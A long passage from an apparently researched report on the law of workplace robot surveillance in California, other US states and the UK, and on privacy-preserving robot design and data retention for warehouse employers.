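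The final version of SB 947 gives workers less than earlier proposals did. A predecessor, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems were used in decisions about them, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it required notification even for harmless tools. Earlier drafts of SB 947, listed in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of 12 months of their data. Under the final version, workers can obtain only a description of the data, and only the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law. A union can also waive the law in a collective agreement if the agreement itself protects workers from algorithmic management.

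#### Bathrooms: AB 1331

The definition of a workplace surveillance tool in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) includes any device that collects data on employees' activities by means other than direct observation by a person, such as video, geolocation or continuous time-tracking. This covers both a robot's camera and its task log. However, the ban applies only to monitoring employees in a bathroom.

The law is harder to apply when a cleaning robot enters a room where monitoring is restricted. Its operator could argue that the robot uses its sensors to avoid people, not to monitor them, and the wording of the law could support that argument as long as the robot stores nothing. Storing images would make the robot's use much harder to defend. The operator can avoid the dispute by sending the robot in only when the room is empty.

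The ban does not cover a log that shows someone walking towards the toilets. The law also lets employers check surveillance tools for "one-time entry and exit". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331 (Elhawary)* describes a 2025 version that also covered break rooms, locker rooms and cafeterias, and mentioned data on how often workers used them. An older statute, section 435 of the Labor Code, prohibits audio and video recording in locker rooms and changing rooms, but neither it nor the newer law stops a robot from filming a break room.

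Workers may leave surveillance tools, such as handheld scanners, behind when they enter a bathroom. An employer can still require them to carry a badge for identification or safety if the badge records no sound or video and contains no AI. A tag that a picking robot reads might qualify.

#### Emotions and neural data: AB 1883

AB 1883 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state. A humanoid robot whose software labels a colleague "frustrated" would fall under the ban. However, the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) also permits tools used "to ensure safety", without requiring that they be necessary for safety. An employer could try to defend mood detection near heavy machinery as a safety measure.

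The law also prohibits using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the brain or nerves. Ordinary robot cameras don't collect this data, but the ban might cover a wristband that reads a remote operator's nerve signals to steer a humanoid's hand. An employer planning to use one should get legal advice before January.

As late as May 2026, the bill also prohibited inferences from a person's gait and restricted face recognition, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026). Both provisions were later removed, so an employer could use the gait programs that Wang and colleagues tested to identify a Californian worker from a robot's LiDAR without breaching this law.

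It isn't entirely clear who can claim the penalty. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes that Senate amendments removed workers' right to sue, yet one clause still lists employees among those who may recover the penalty. Robin Feldman, a San Francisco law professor quoted in SmarterArticles, thinks the bills leave enforcement to the government alone.

### When robot data count towards a warehouse quota

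California's warehouse quota law has applied since January 2022 and may matter more to pickers than the new laws. It covers employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, so it would cover the hypothetical warehouse with 120 workers. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2021) defines a quota as a standard that requires a certain speed or amount of work within a set time, where falling short can harm the worker's employment. When hiring someone, the employer must describe in writing each quota and the possible consequences of missing it.

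The law's definition of "employee work speed data" fits the data robots collect well, although the law does not mention robots. The definition includes rates of work and time that the employer classifies as spent performing or not performing tasks. The seconds between a robot's arrival and a worker's confirmation would count if the employer used them to judge performance against a quota. The definition probably does not apply if the employer sets no quota and uses the times only to route robots.

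A robot's pace may count as a quota even if nobody states a number. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* gives the example of a quota that requires workers to clear a conveyor at the speed of the belt. By analogy, pickers who must keep up with a robot work under a quota if falling behind can lead to a bad review. The department also treats a requirement to be constantly active as unlawful, because it leaves no time for breaks or the toilet.

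Time that a worker spends complying with safety rules legally counts as productive. If site safety rules require a worker to step out of the aisle while a robot passes, recording those seconds as idle time is both legally and factually wrong.

Workers who believe that a quota made them miss a break or violate a safety rule can request their last 90 days of speed data, which the employer must supply within 21 days. For a picker who makes 240 stops a day and works 22 days a month, the data would include about 15,840 stop records. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of the worker's first request in a calendar year, the law presumes retaliation until the employer proves otherwise.

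New York's law, in force since June 2023, refers to idle time more directly. Counsel Stack's *§ 780. Definitions* includes standards that divide a worker's actions into time spent performing tasks and time not performing them. Fisher Phillips' *Weakened Warehouse Worker Protection Act* explains that employers must announce changes to a quota within two business days and that workers can request combined figures for similar employees. These figures can show whether one worker was slow or late robots delayed everyone.

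Connecticut's law, which took effect on 1 July 2026, goes furthest. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Attention Connecticut Warehouse Employers*, a quota includes tallying the time a worker spends doing or not doing an activity, as well as ranking workers against each other. Employers may not set a standard for total output over less than a full workday, or one based solely on ranking. A target of 95 picks per hour would therefore be unlawful, and a leaderboard on a robot's screen could trigger the notice duties. Workers can sue for damages. But the law applies only to employers with at least 250 employees at one site or 1,000 in the state, so it would not cover the hypothetical warehouse.

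Connecticut also requires employers that use quotas to keep each worker's speed data for three years. In France, Amazon could not justify keeping every indicator for 31 days. A company with warehouses in both places needs a separate deletion period for each, unless it stops setting individual quotas and collecting speed data in Connecticut, which would end its duty to keep records there.

*Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*, by Sarchet, Anthony and colleagues, lists similar laws in Minnesota, Washington and Oregon. Rhode Island's law starts in January 2027. SB 947 leaves California's quota notices in place, so an employer there may have to give a worker one notice about the quota and another about the software that enforced it.

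### California's privacy rules on automated decisions

California's consumer privacy law also protects employees, which is unusual among the states. According to Littler's *California’s Long-Awaited Final Regulations*, the law covers companies with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, though it can also cover smaller companies that process large volumes of personal data. New regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using automated decision technology have until 1 January 2027 to meet the rules on it.

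Those rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a tool falls outside them only if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output with other information, and has the authority to change the decision. This standard is stricter than SB 947's corroboration requirement, since rereading the robot's log would hardly meet it.

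Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* lists hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension, termination and the assignment of work among the covered employment decisions, but not warnings. Read literally, the rules could therefore cover fleet software that chooses each picker's next shelf. The GDPR's article on automated decisions normally does not cover such software. The employer would have to give notice before using it, but workers could not necessarily opt out, because the regulations exempt tools that only allocate work or pay from the opt-out if they do so without unlawful discrimination.

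Employers must also assess the risks before using systematic observation, such as video or location tracking, to infer how well someone works. Using robot logs to report on an individual worker's pace would very likely require such an assessment, even if a manager makes every decision.

### Face recognition in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act applies to a robot that recognises workers' faces to log them in. A company must first tell each person in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It also needs a public policy for destroying the data. An employer may make the release a condition of employment, so a signed release can be enough in Illinois even though it would carry little legal weight under EU law.

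The law lists retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Every means of biometric identification that Locus claims in its patent would raise the question of whether the employer needs a release. Gait and body shape are not on the list, so an employer could identify people from point clouds without a release. The law probably doesn't cover a robot that only detects that someone is present either, although companies and plaintiffs have often fought over when measuring a face with software counts as scanning its geometry.

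Workers can sue without proving further harm, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. On that reading, a robot that recognised one picker at 240 stops in a day could in theory create a liability of $240,000. The legislature amended the law in 2024 so that a person can recover only once when the same company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. For 120 workers, the liability would still be $120,000 to $600,000.

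### Organising and bargaining under federal law

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union. Employers may not spy on that activity or give workers the impression that they do. They may watch activity that workers carry out openly, but recording it without a good reason can be unlawful because it tends to intimidate workers.

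An employer probably would not violate the act merely because a robot on its normal route passes two workers discussing wages. Sending the robot to patrol the car park while organisers hand out leaflets, or saving its video of a union meeting, very likely would violate it. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, does not appear to have ruled on a case involving a mobile robot.

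In October 2022 the Board's chief prosecutor, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed a broader test in a memo. An employer's surveillance and management technology, taken as a whole, would be presumptively unlawful if it tended to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity. This test would have suited robot fleets, because their full record shows who meets whom even though no single log entry looks threatening. Her acting successor withdrew the memo in February 2025, and the Board does not appear to have adopted the test. As of December 2026, workers therefore have to rely on the older, narrower cases.

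Where employees have a union, the employer must usually bargain before introducing new surveillance, as the Board held for hidden cameras in *Colgate-Palmolive* in 1997. The same reasoning fits a robot that collects new data on individuals, especially if managers can use the data for discipline. An employer might argue that the robot merely replaces an older way of measuring the same thing. The Board accepted that argument in 1976 when time clocks replaced handwritten attendance records, but it is harder to apply to a robot that adds video and location data.

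This duty gives unions less power than a German works council has. If honest negotiations reach a deadlock, the employer can generally go ahead. A breach also does not necessarily help the workers whom the equipment caught. After the brewer Anheuser-Busch installed hidden cameras without bargaining, the Board found a violation but declined to reverse the discipline based on the recordings. However, a union can request information relevant to its work, which may include the log that led to a member's warning.

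### British guidance and the order against Serco Leisure

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so an employer there still needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for each use of a robot's data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published guidance titled *Employment practices and data protection: monitoring workers* in October 2023. The guidance covers contractors and gig workers as well as employees.

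The guidance is much the same as the EU rules on using the least intrusive means, notifying workers and carrying out impact assessments. Nothing in the guidance is specific to robots.

The ICO applied the necessity test in February 2024, when it ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, and several related organisations to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to check attendance. They had processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. Serco Leisure could not show why it needed biometrics when cards or fobs would do, and it had not proactively offered staff an alternative. The ICO gave the organisations three months to destroy any biometric data that the law did not oblige them to keep, but did not fine them.

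Serco's scanners were fixed, so the order applies to robots by analogy, but its reasoning is easy to extend. A robot that could identify a picker by a PIN or badge does not need to scan the picker's face. In Illinois, a properly obtained signature could have made the same face login lawful.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed some of the rules, and its main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. Employers may now let software alone make significant decisions on most legal bases, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health information. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if the person asks. These duties apply unless a human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

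The act also lists recognised interests, including detecting crime, that no longer have to be balanced against the individual's interests. An employer searching robot footage for a thief may benefit, but still has to show that the search is necessary. The change does not help employers justify pace reports, because working slowly is not a crime.

### A 25-minute gap under both systems

Suppose the robot log shows no confirmed pick for one worker between 10:40 and 11:05, and the fleet software recommends a written warning for 25 minutes of idle time. In fact, the worker waited nine minutes for a late robot, took a ten-minute rest break, and spent six minutes going to the toilet and back. The log shows when the robot arrived, but the explanations for the other 16 minutes come from the break schedule and the worker.

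If the warehouse is in California and this happens in December 2026, SB 947 does not apply yet, and no general rule requires a human to look at the recommendation. The quota law does apply, so if the idle-time limit works as a quota, the employer may not punish the worker for taking a rest break, using the toilet, or breaking a standard it never disclosed. A written warning resembles the negative review that the state's labour department gives as an example of adverse action.

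From July 2027 a supervisor would also have to corroborate the recommendation if the employer primarily relied on it. SB 947 doesn't define discipline, but a formal warning would naturally count. Only rereading the two timestamps might satisfy the wording, but a supervisor who checked the robot's arrival time and the break schedule would find the output misleading, and the employer could then no longer use it. The privacy rules on automated decisions probably wouldn't apply, because they don't list warnings, but they could if the software also suspended the worker or cut a bonus.

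The answer changes if the worker spent the six minutes urging colleagues to demand higher pay. An employer can generally require people to work during working time, but it may not enforce that rule only against conversations about pay. The union or the worker would want to see how the employer treated similar gaps when workers were talking about football.

As under the EU rules, an employer running an English warehouse must have told staff before 10:40 that it may use the log for discipline, and must justify that use separately if it introduced the log only to route robots.

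The employer should then follow the disciplinary code of Acas, the public body for workplace relations. This means establishing the facts, showing the worker the evidence, holding a meeting before deciding and allowing an appeal. If the meeting could lead to a formal warning, the worker may bring a colleague or union representative. Those steps would probably reveal the late robot and the break. They would also provide meaningful human involvement, as long as the manager was free to reject the recommendation.

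If the software sent the warning by itself, the safeguards in the 2025 act would apply only if the warning had a legal or similarly significant effect. Whether a first warning has such an effect is debatable, but a final warning, or one that costs the worker a bonus, is more likely to. In either case, the worker could request the personal data in the log and would normally receive it within a month. SB 947 entitles a Californian only to a description. The Californian may be able to get the data under the quota law or the general privacy law, but has to know to ask under one of those laws.

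## Designing the robot to collect and keep less

An employer cannot search, leak or hand over a recording that the robot never made. The robot's design determines how much data exists, while laws and works agreements restrict what people may do with it.

A sensor captures an image, a chip processes it, and the robot's main computer uses it to steer. Software may then write the image to disk, send it to the fleet server and copy it to the manufacturer's cloud. Engineers can drop data at any of these stages. Dropping it early protects workers best, because no later copy can leak, but it also limits engineers the most, because they can't recover a detail that the sensor never captured. CMS points out that Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires data protection by design, refers to the state of the art. The capabilities of existing sensors therefore help determine what the law can require of a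 new robot.

### Capturing less detail

The simplest safeguard is a camera with fewer pixels. A 16 × 16 image has 256 pixels, compared with about two million in an image from the Unitree G1's camera. At that resolution, text is unreadable and a face usually covers only a few pixels.

Huang, Pan and colleagues (2025), a robotics group at the University of Bonn, tested whether a robot can still find its way using very low-resolution images. In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs*, they trained software to label what each part of such an image shows, for example floor, table or sofa. They then sent a small service robot to find a sofa, chair, table or painting. It succeeded in 34 of 40 trials (85.0%), compared with 37 (92.5%) for a program using 384 × 384 pixels. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

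The researchers also showed an AI model 130 images of faces, bank cards, passports and private chats, and asked whether each contained readable private information. The table shows the model's answers alongside the labelling accuracy, measured as the average overlap between the predicted and true areas of each kind of object.

| Image size in pixels | Images with no readable private information | Labelling accuracy |
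|---|---:|---:|
| 384 × 384 | 27% | 35.6% |
| 32 × 32 | 66% | 29.8% |
| 16 × 16 | 100% | 27.2% |
| 8 × 8 | 100% | 16.2% |

The perfect score at 16 × 16 does not guarantee privacy. The model still flagged 63% of the faces at that size when asked only whether an image contained private information, readable or not. Nobody tried to match the images to names. A supervisor who knows which eight people are working in zone C might recognise one of them by a red jacket, even if a stranger might not. The researchers also shrank ordinary images instead of using a low-resolution sensor, so a detailed image existed for a moment. A product would have to avoid capturing that detailed image to get the full benefit.

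*Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a robot reduce its camera resolution as it gets closer to what it is viewing. In the study, 149 people judged images from a robot approaching sensitive things such as a face or a passport. From more than three metres away, the most common view was that 32 × 32 pixels contained nothing private. At less than half a metre, people mostly chose 16 × 16 or 8 × 8. The participants were mostly young adults answering online, not warehouse staff, but the idea suits a picking-assist robot, which waits within arm's reach at every stop and so would need the strictest setting there.

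Adding a depth camera makes up for much of the missing colour detail. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB* (Huang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) combined depth images of 640 × 480 points with colour images of 16 × 12. The program labelled indoor scenes with 72.2% accuracy, against 71.2% for a strong program with full colour. On an unfamiliar set of images it scored 41.2% and the full-colour program 50.6%, so the low-resolution approach may do worse in a building it was not trained on. A robot can also use depth alone, but *Depth-Only Open-Vocabulary 3D Semantic Segmentation For Privacy-Preserving Robotic Applications* (Huang, Pan and Bennewitz, 2026) found that this makes predictions less reliable.

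Combining depth images with low-resolution ones hides documents and faces well. A text-reading program recovered 331 of 384 pieces of text from full-colour images and none from the depth or low-resolution images. An AI model identified hair colour, eye colour and glasses with 95% accuracy in full-colour images but got none right from either reduced type. However, the depth images keep their full detail, and body shape and gait can identify people in depth recordings. This robot could therefore drive past a screen showing payroll data without capturing the data, but its stored recordings would not be anonymous.

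All these robots were looking for furniture and doors. The experiments did not measure whether a robot with a low-resolution camera brakes in time to avoid hitting a hand, so a manufacturer has to prove that separately or leave the braking to a safety scanner. Buyers should also ask for the camera's resolution in pixels, because Brain Corp describes the cameras on its floor scrubbers and similar robots as low-resolution, which could mean 640 × 480 or 16 × 16.

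### Processing images on the sensor

Many sensor chips now include a small AI processor that can detect a person or estimate a posture before the main computer receives anything. CMS describes a design in which only a result such as "person two metres away" leaves the sensor. Each new image overwrites the last, so at 15 images per second each exists for about 67 milliseconds. The raw image can't end up in a debug file or a full sensor log, because the computer that writes those files never receives it.

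If the main computer has to process the images, it can hold them in working memory, which loses its contents without power, and discard them immediately. CMS adds that data discarded like this fall outside the Data Act's right of access, so the employer cannot demand them from the manufacturer. The robot can also recognise a wake word locally instead of streaming all audio to the cloud.

The main drawback of keeping less data is that faults are harder to diagnose. If a robot brakes for a person who was not there, an engineer has only the message "person two metres away" and cannot see that a coat on a hook caused it. Engineers also cannot run better software on old images, because the robot did not keep them. A temporary debug mode that saves images would help, provided that it ends automatically and workers can see when it is on. Without those limits, a technician could switch off the privacy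 setting and use the robot's camera as an ordinary one.

The results a robot sends can still reveal a great deal, even if its images stay on the robot. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (Xu and Ayday, 2026) compared three kinds of map that a household robot might send to other software instead of its images. In 120 simulated home scenes, the robot always reached its destination, by equally efficient routes, with all three kinds. But a program that tried to match a slightly altered map to the right home succeeded 53% of the time with one kind and 97% with another. More abstract maps were not reliably safer, and two of the kinds swapped places in the safety ranking in a second set of simulated houses.

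The same study shows that a robot can withhold some data and still work well. When the robot sent the area it was heading for instead of the name of the object, a program could hardly guess the object any more, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Making the shapes of obstacles coarser reduced leakage only moderately and made collision checks less accurate.

These were homes without workers, so the results apply to a warehouse only by analogy. The useful lesson is to ask what data the receiving software needs. To plan the next trip, a fleet server needs data showing that someone has finished loading robot 7 and that a picker is free near shelf C-14, but it doesn't need the picker's login. The order system may have to keep that login to trace mistakes, but the robot's log can omit it.

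### Separating safety from analysis

CMS recommends separate data paths for safety and analysis. On the safety path, a scanner or an on-sensor detector sends its result straight to the brake controller, and the robot stores little more than the fact that it stopped. The analysis path receives a less detailed copy without worker numbers. Data must flow only from the safety path to the analysis path, so that a fault in the analysis software, or a decision to switch it off, cannot affect the brakes.

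The separation costs money because it may require a second sensor or processor and more testing. But it lets anyone test the claim that the robot needs the analysis for safety, by switching the analysis off and checking whether the robot still stops for a test dummy. If one camera serves both paths, the manufacturer should demonstrate this test before delivery.

### Blurring before storage

If a robot has to store images, software can first hide the people in them. The choice of method matters because images that look equally obscured can retain different amounts of detail. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which spreads the detail out without fully deleting it. Pixelation divides the area into blocks and keeps only the average colour of each.

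In *Privacy Blur*, a Meta study, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) reversed blurring by searching for an image that gave the same result when blurred. After a light blur, this raised the share of licence plate characters that a program could read from 35% to 88%, and after a stronger one, from 26% to 60%. When plates were pixelated into 4 × 4 blocks, the share stayed at 24.6%, close to the program's score when the whole plate was one flat colour. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the software had blurred the image, and for ethical reasons they did not try to recognise people. But a supplier that promises "irreversible" blurring, as Nilfisk does, should be able to name its method.

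Pixelation is less effective when there are few possible answers. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a program on pixelated handwritten digits, and it then identified 84% of new digits reduced to a 4 × 4 grid of blocks. With less tidy photographs of house numbers, it was right 55% of the time, and it did little better than guessing on either kind of image when it was reduced to a single flat colour. The program had ten digits to choose from, and one identifying pickers in zone C would have only eight people. Faces are harder to identify than digits, but an employer that pixelates them should use very few blocks or cover the face completely.

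Hiding faces in training images only slightly reduces the accuracy of the software trained on them. In the Meta study, replacing each face with one flat colour reduced accuracy in recognising objects from 75.9% to 75.4%. Estimating people's postures suffered somewhat more, with the score falling from 63.5 to 61.2. Hiding the whole body does more harm. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) reviews experiments in which every method of full-body anonymisation made software severely worse at detecting people's outlines and postures.

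Blurring the robot's live view is riskier than blurring a stored copy. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), a robot arm succeeded in 95% of 21 trials under normal conditions and 80% of 30 trials under blur, though the margins of error overlap. Training also seems to make a difference. In simulations for *PolicyTrim* (2026), one program succeeded 80% of the time with blurred images, and a version trained to work more efficiently succeeded 88% of the time.

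Blurring also depends on finding the right part of the image. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) describes software that conceals sensitive objects in video while the robot is driving and calculates the probability that it has succeeded. Average success ratios were 0.94 to 0.97, but in one demonstration the calculated guarantee for the whole run was only 0.81. A single missed frame can show a face, so concealment must be more reliable for long recordings than for single pictures.

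Developers need images of people to train the blurring software. Hako recorded people for a limited period to develop the face-pixelating program for the cleaning machines it sells, and says it deletes the recordings once development ends. That is a reasonable trade-off if the recording does stop.

### Saving only events

A ring buffer saves a clip when a defined event occurs and overwrites everything else. A hypothetical robot has four cameras, each producing 5 megabits of video per second, and works 16 hours a day.

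- **All video:** four cameras produce 20 megabits, or 2.5 megabytes, per second. Over 57,600 seconds, that makes 144,000 megabytes, or 144 GB.
- **Events only:** six events of 30 seconds make 180 seconds. At 2.5 megabytes per second, that is 450 MB.

The ring buffer keeps about 0.3% of the video, which cuts the daily total for a fleet of 20 robots from 2.88 TB to 9 GB.

Workers appear in more of the saved video than that percentage suggests, because robots brake hard or bump into things mostly when people are near. If the trigger instead saved a clip each time the robot slowed down for someone, and this happened 200 times a day, the robot would keep 15 GB, about a tenth of the day's video, and nearly all of it would show people at close range. An agreement should therefore specify what counts as an event, how long a clip lasts and how many clips a robot may save per day before someone checks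 the trigger.

Thirty seconds of video from all four cameras take up only 75 MB, so the buffer fits easily in working memory, and switching off the robot erases it. But a collision that cuts the power also erases the evidence, so the robot needs a small reserve battery to finish saving the clip. Nobody should be able to open the buffer remotely between events, since that would turn it into a live view.

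The same approach works for full sensor logs. CMS recommends selective logging, which records only the channels an engineer needs. For example, motor currents and speeds may be enough to investigate a slipping wheel, and the log can leave out camera footage.

### Zones, shutters and lights

In the simplest no-record zone, software compares the robot's position with a boundary on its map and stops saving images when the robot crosses it. But the camera can still film the zone from outside, so a robot in an aisle might record everyone in a break room through the open door. The software should instead calculate which area is in view and stop saving images as soon as that area touches the zone.

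Masks failed to hide people at Amazon's Passo Corese warehouse even though the cameras there were fixed, so a no-video zone for a moving camera needs a practical test. Someone can drive the robot along the zone's boundary, trigger a few events and check what it saved. A collision inside the zone leaves no video, but the robot can still save its own speed and the scanner's stop signal, which may be enough to establish whether it braked.

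A shutter is easier to trust than software. *Ask Before It Tells* (2026) describes a bedside robot whose camera turns to the wall and retracts its lens when someone shows it a palm. This is meant to let people see that the robot is not watching, without having to trust an indicator. The reported trials did not use this function, and whether people understand it remains untested.

A picking-assist robot could cover its navigation camera while it stands still for a worker to load it, though not while driving. Closing a shutter at every stop would prevent all 136,800 images of one worker per shift in the earlier example, while the laser scanner stayed on. The robot would have to open the shutter and check its surroundings before leaving. If that took two seconds, 240 stops would add eight minutes. The robot also could not use that camera to confirm that the worker had loaded the right item,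 which some buyers will find unacceptable.

The recording light that CMS suggests would be more useful as two separate signals, one for saving images and one for a remote person watching. A light that meant "camera on" would never go out on a robot that navigates by camera, and workers would soon ignore it. Engineers should wire the first signal to the circuit that writes to storage, so that no software update can make the robot save images with the light off. With a ring buffer, the light comes on only after the event, so the notice to staff has to explain that the clip includes the seconds before the light came on. The light lets workers notice when the robot breaks the agreed rules, though it doesn't prevent any recording.

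### Planning movements that keep people out of view

A robot can also take a different route or turn its camera away. The software that makes this choice is called a motion planner, and it normally looks for the shortest path without collisions. Shome, Kingston and Kavraki (2023), in *Robots as AI Double Agents*, added a privacy cost. They drew a protected region around each person's head and divided each path into short pieces. The planner multiplies the length of a piece by a weight, *w*, if the camera has a protected region in view, and divides it by *w* if not:

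cost = *w* × (length with a person in view) + (1/*w*) × (length without)

With a weight of 2, a metre with someone in view counts four times as much as a metre without. With a weight of 1, only length matters. With a negative weight, a metre with someone in view counts less than one without. Three invented routes show the effect, with the lowest value in each column in bold.

| Route | Length | Person in view for | Cost, *w* = 1 | Cost, *w* = 2 | Cost, *w* = −2 |
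|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct | 10 m | 4 m | **10** | 11 | 14 |
| Detour | 13 m | 0 m | 13 | **6.5** | 26 |
| Past the workers | 14 m | 12 m | 14 | 25 | **10** |

The researchers tested this in simulation with Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. In two set-ups, the robot worked opposite one or three people with the camera on its wrist. In a third, it drove among nine people with the camera on its movable head. The simulated camera covered a 42-degree cone with a range of two metres, and each protected region was a sphere with a 40 cm radius. For each weight, the researchers ran 100 random tasks and measured the length of the path and the share of it on which the cone touched a protected region.

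Without a privacy penalty, the robot facing three people had at least one of them in view for about a quarter of its path. Penalising such views cut the share to below 0.25% in every set-up, and the paths stayed relatively short. With a weight of −2, which rewards views of people, they were in view for more than 58% of the path on average, while the path grew to less than 1.4 times its normal length. Shome and colleagues consider this increase small enough that it could hide deliberate spying. Staff at a busy warehouse would probably notice routes 40% longer, but they might blame congestion. Since changing a single number can turn the protective setting into the intrusive one, the works agreement's rules on software changes should also cover planner settings.

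The simulated people stood still and the planner was given their positions, whereas real pickers move and a robot has to detect them before it can turn its camera away. The safety scanner would therefore have to keep tracking people even while the colour camera points away from them. The protected regions also covered only heads, so the camera could still film someone's hands at work.

Later work has been tested outside simulation but not yet in warehouses. *PANav* (2024) uses an AI model that interprets images to plan routes around private activities, and it has been tested on a real robot in an office. By contrast, the planner in *Look as You Leap* (2025) keeps a chosen object or person in the camera's view as the robot moves, which is useful for monitoring a patient and would be just as useful for following a worker. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review of robots that move to get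 a better view, argues that such systems must control where they look, for how long, and what happens to the images afterwards.

### When robots learn from footage

These safeguards reduce what a robot records, but the makers of humanoids want richer recordings. CMS gives the example of Northstar, a humanoid that the start-up UMA presented in Paris in July 2026, which learns new tasks by watching a person do them. A 16 × 16 image would probably have too little detail for such a robot to learn how to fold a carton. Manufacturers also have a safety argument, because a robot trained on data without people may not behave safely around them.

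Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for that argument in *HABIT*. They recorded 164 hours of two robot arms working with a person on 60 tasks, such as sorting waste side by side. They then trained two existing robot models on some of these tasks, once with recordings that included the person and once with recordings of the robot alone. The models trained on recordings with people collided with their human partner much less often, and succeeded more often in tasks where both worked in the same space.

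The study supports recording people, but not recording employees during their normal work. Song and colleagues used ten human operators in staged sessions. In an early version, the people controlling the robot only paused when someone approached, and the trained robot often collided with its partner. It learned to give way only after the people controlling it had deliberately pulled the arms back in every such situation. Passive footage from a warehouse would contain few such clear demonstrations. A manufacturer can fairly reply that ten people in one room don't represent every workplace, a limit that Song and colleagues acknowledge.

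Manufacturers also keep recordings to monitor their products and to defend themselves in liability cases. CMS accepts these as legitimate interests, but event clips and selective logs can serve most of them. Only training seems to require large amounts of ordinary footage, and there are three alternatives to using such footage.

**On-device learning** keeps the recordings on site. In federated learning, each robot or site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, which the manufacturer combines. The manufacturer's staff and labelling contractors never need to see the images. The employer still has them and could search them unless the system deletes them after each round of training. The changes to the model may also reveal something about the training data. Engineers can't look at the scene in which a robot failed, which makes its mistakes harder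 to correct. *SoK* (2026), a review of robot security and privacy, cites a federated learning system for assembly work shared by people and robots, but finds that privacy safeguards for robots remain fragmented.

**Consented recording sessions** give the manufacturer full-quality images of people who know how the images will be used. The manufacturer has to pay for wages and studio time, and the recordings leave out situations that nobody thought to stage. Manufacturers may need less footage than they suggest. HABIT's 164 hours are about a twentieth of the 3,300 hours that the hypothetical warehouse fleet would film in a month. Training on HABIT's other tasks also helped a model learn waste sorting. It needed only 50 demonstrations to do as well as a model without that training did with 200. A manufacturer could therefore build a general collection with paid volunteers, then record a short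 session at each customer's site with employees who agree to take part and lose nothing if they refuse.

**Synthetic data** come from simulations or image generators. Fully simulated workers have no privacy to protect, and engineers can simulate accidents that would be too dangerous to stage. But simulated people behave as their programmers expect, and robots most need practice with people who behave unexpectedly. A partly synthetic method replaces the person in real footage. *Robots that Collaborate* (2026) describes software that masks the human partner and has an image generator repaint the area, so that the robot does not learn to rely on clothing, skin colour or body shape. The software was meant to improve learning, not to protect privacy, and the original recordings still exist. The method would protect workers only if the repainting took place before storage.

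For most manufacturers, consented sessions are the best starting point, since they produce the richest images and raise the fewest legal problems. Synthetic data can add examples of rare accidents, and on-device learning can adapt the robot to a particular building. A manufacturer that still wants footage of employees' daily work should have to name the failure that these methods could not correct, and stop recording once that failure is corrected.

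## Running the system: retention, access, discipline and audit

A robot that discards most of what it senses still keeps some data, such as collision clips, task logs and maps. Whether this data becomes a monitoring tool depends on routine decisions after the launch, such as who may open a clip and whether anyone checks that old files have been deleted. Suppose the robots in the hypothetical warehouse save video only from a ring buffer, and the employer has agreed not to use robot data to report on individual workers' pace.

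### A retention schedule

CMS recommends a retention matrix that sets a period for each class of data and reconciles that period with any duty to keep evidence. The periods in the table are proposals, not legal requirements, and an employer should change any whose reason doesn't fit its site.

| Data | Purpose | Period | Reason for the period | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event clips | Finding the cause of a collision or emergency stop | 14 days, unless someone opens a case | People may report a bruise or a near miss days later | Safety officer together with a works council member |
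| Task logs | Planning trips, tracing late robots | 14 days | One week to produce the zone report, one week to dispute it | Two named planners; workers, for their own records |
| Full sensor logs | Finding a particular fault | Off by default; until the repair, at most 7 days | The engineer needs the recording only while testing | The engineer assigned to the fault |
| Maps | Navigation | Until replaced, then 30 days | The old map is a fallback if the new one has errors | Fleet technicians |
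| Aggregate reports | Staffing and layout | 24 months | Managers can compare two peak seasons | Managers and works council |
| Access records | Checking who opened the other data | 12 months | The yearly audit needs them | Auditor and works council |

The reasons matter more than the numbers, as the French ruling on Amazon's 31-day period showed.

Two weeks of task logs still contain about 2,400 stops for one worker (240 a day over 10 working days). The planners should therefore see the logs without worker numbers. Aggregate reports need a minimum group size, because if only one person worked in zone C on a given night, the "average for zone C" is that person's record.

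The retention schedule also has to cover copies. Deleting a log from the fleet software achieves little if a planner exported it to a spreadsheet or a backup keeps it for a year. The employer can block exports of records about individuals and let backups expire soon after the originals.

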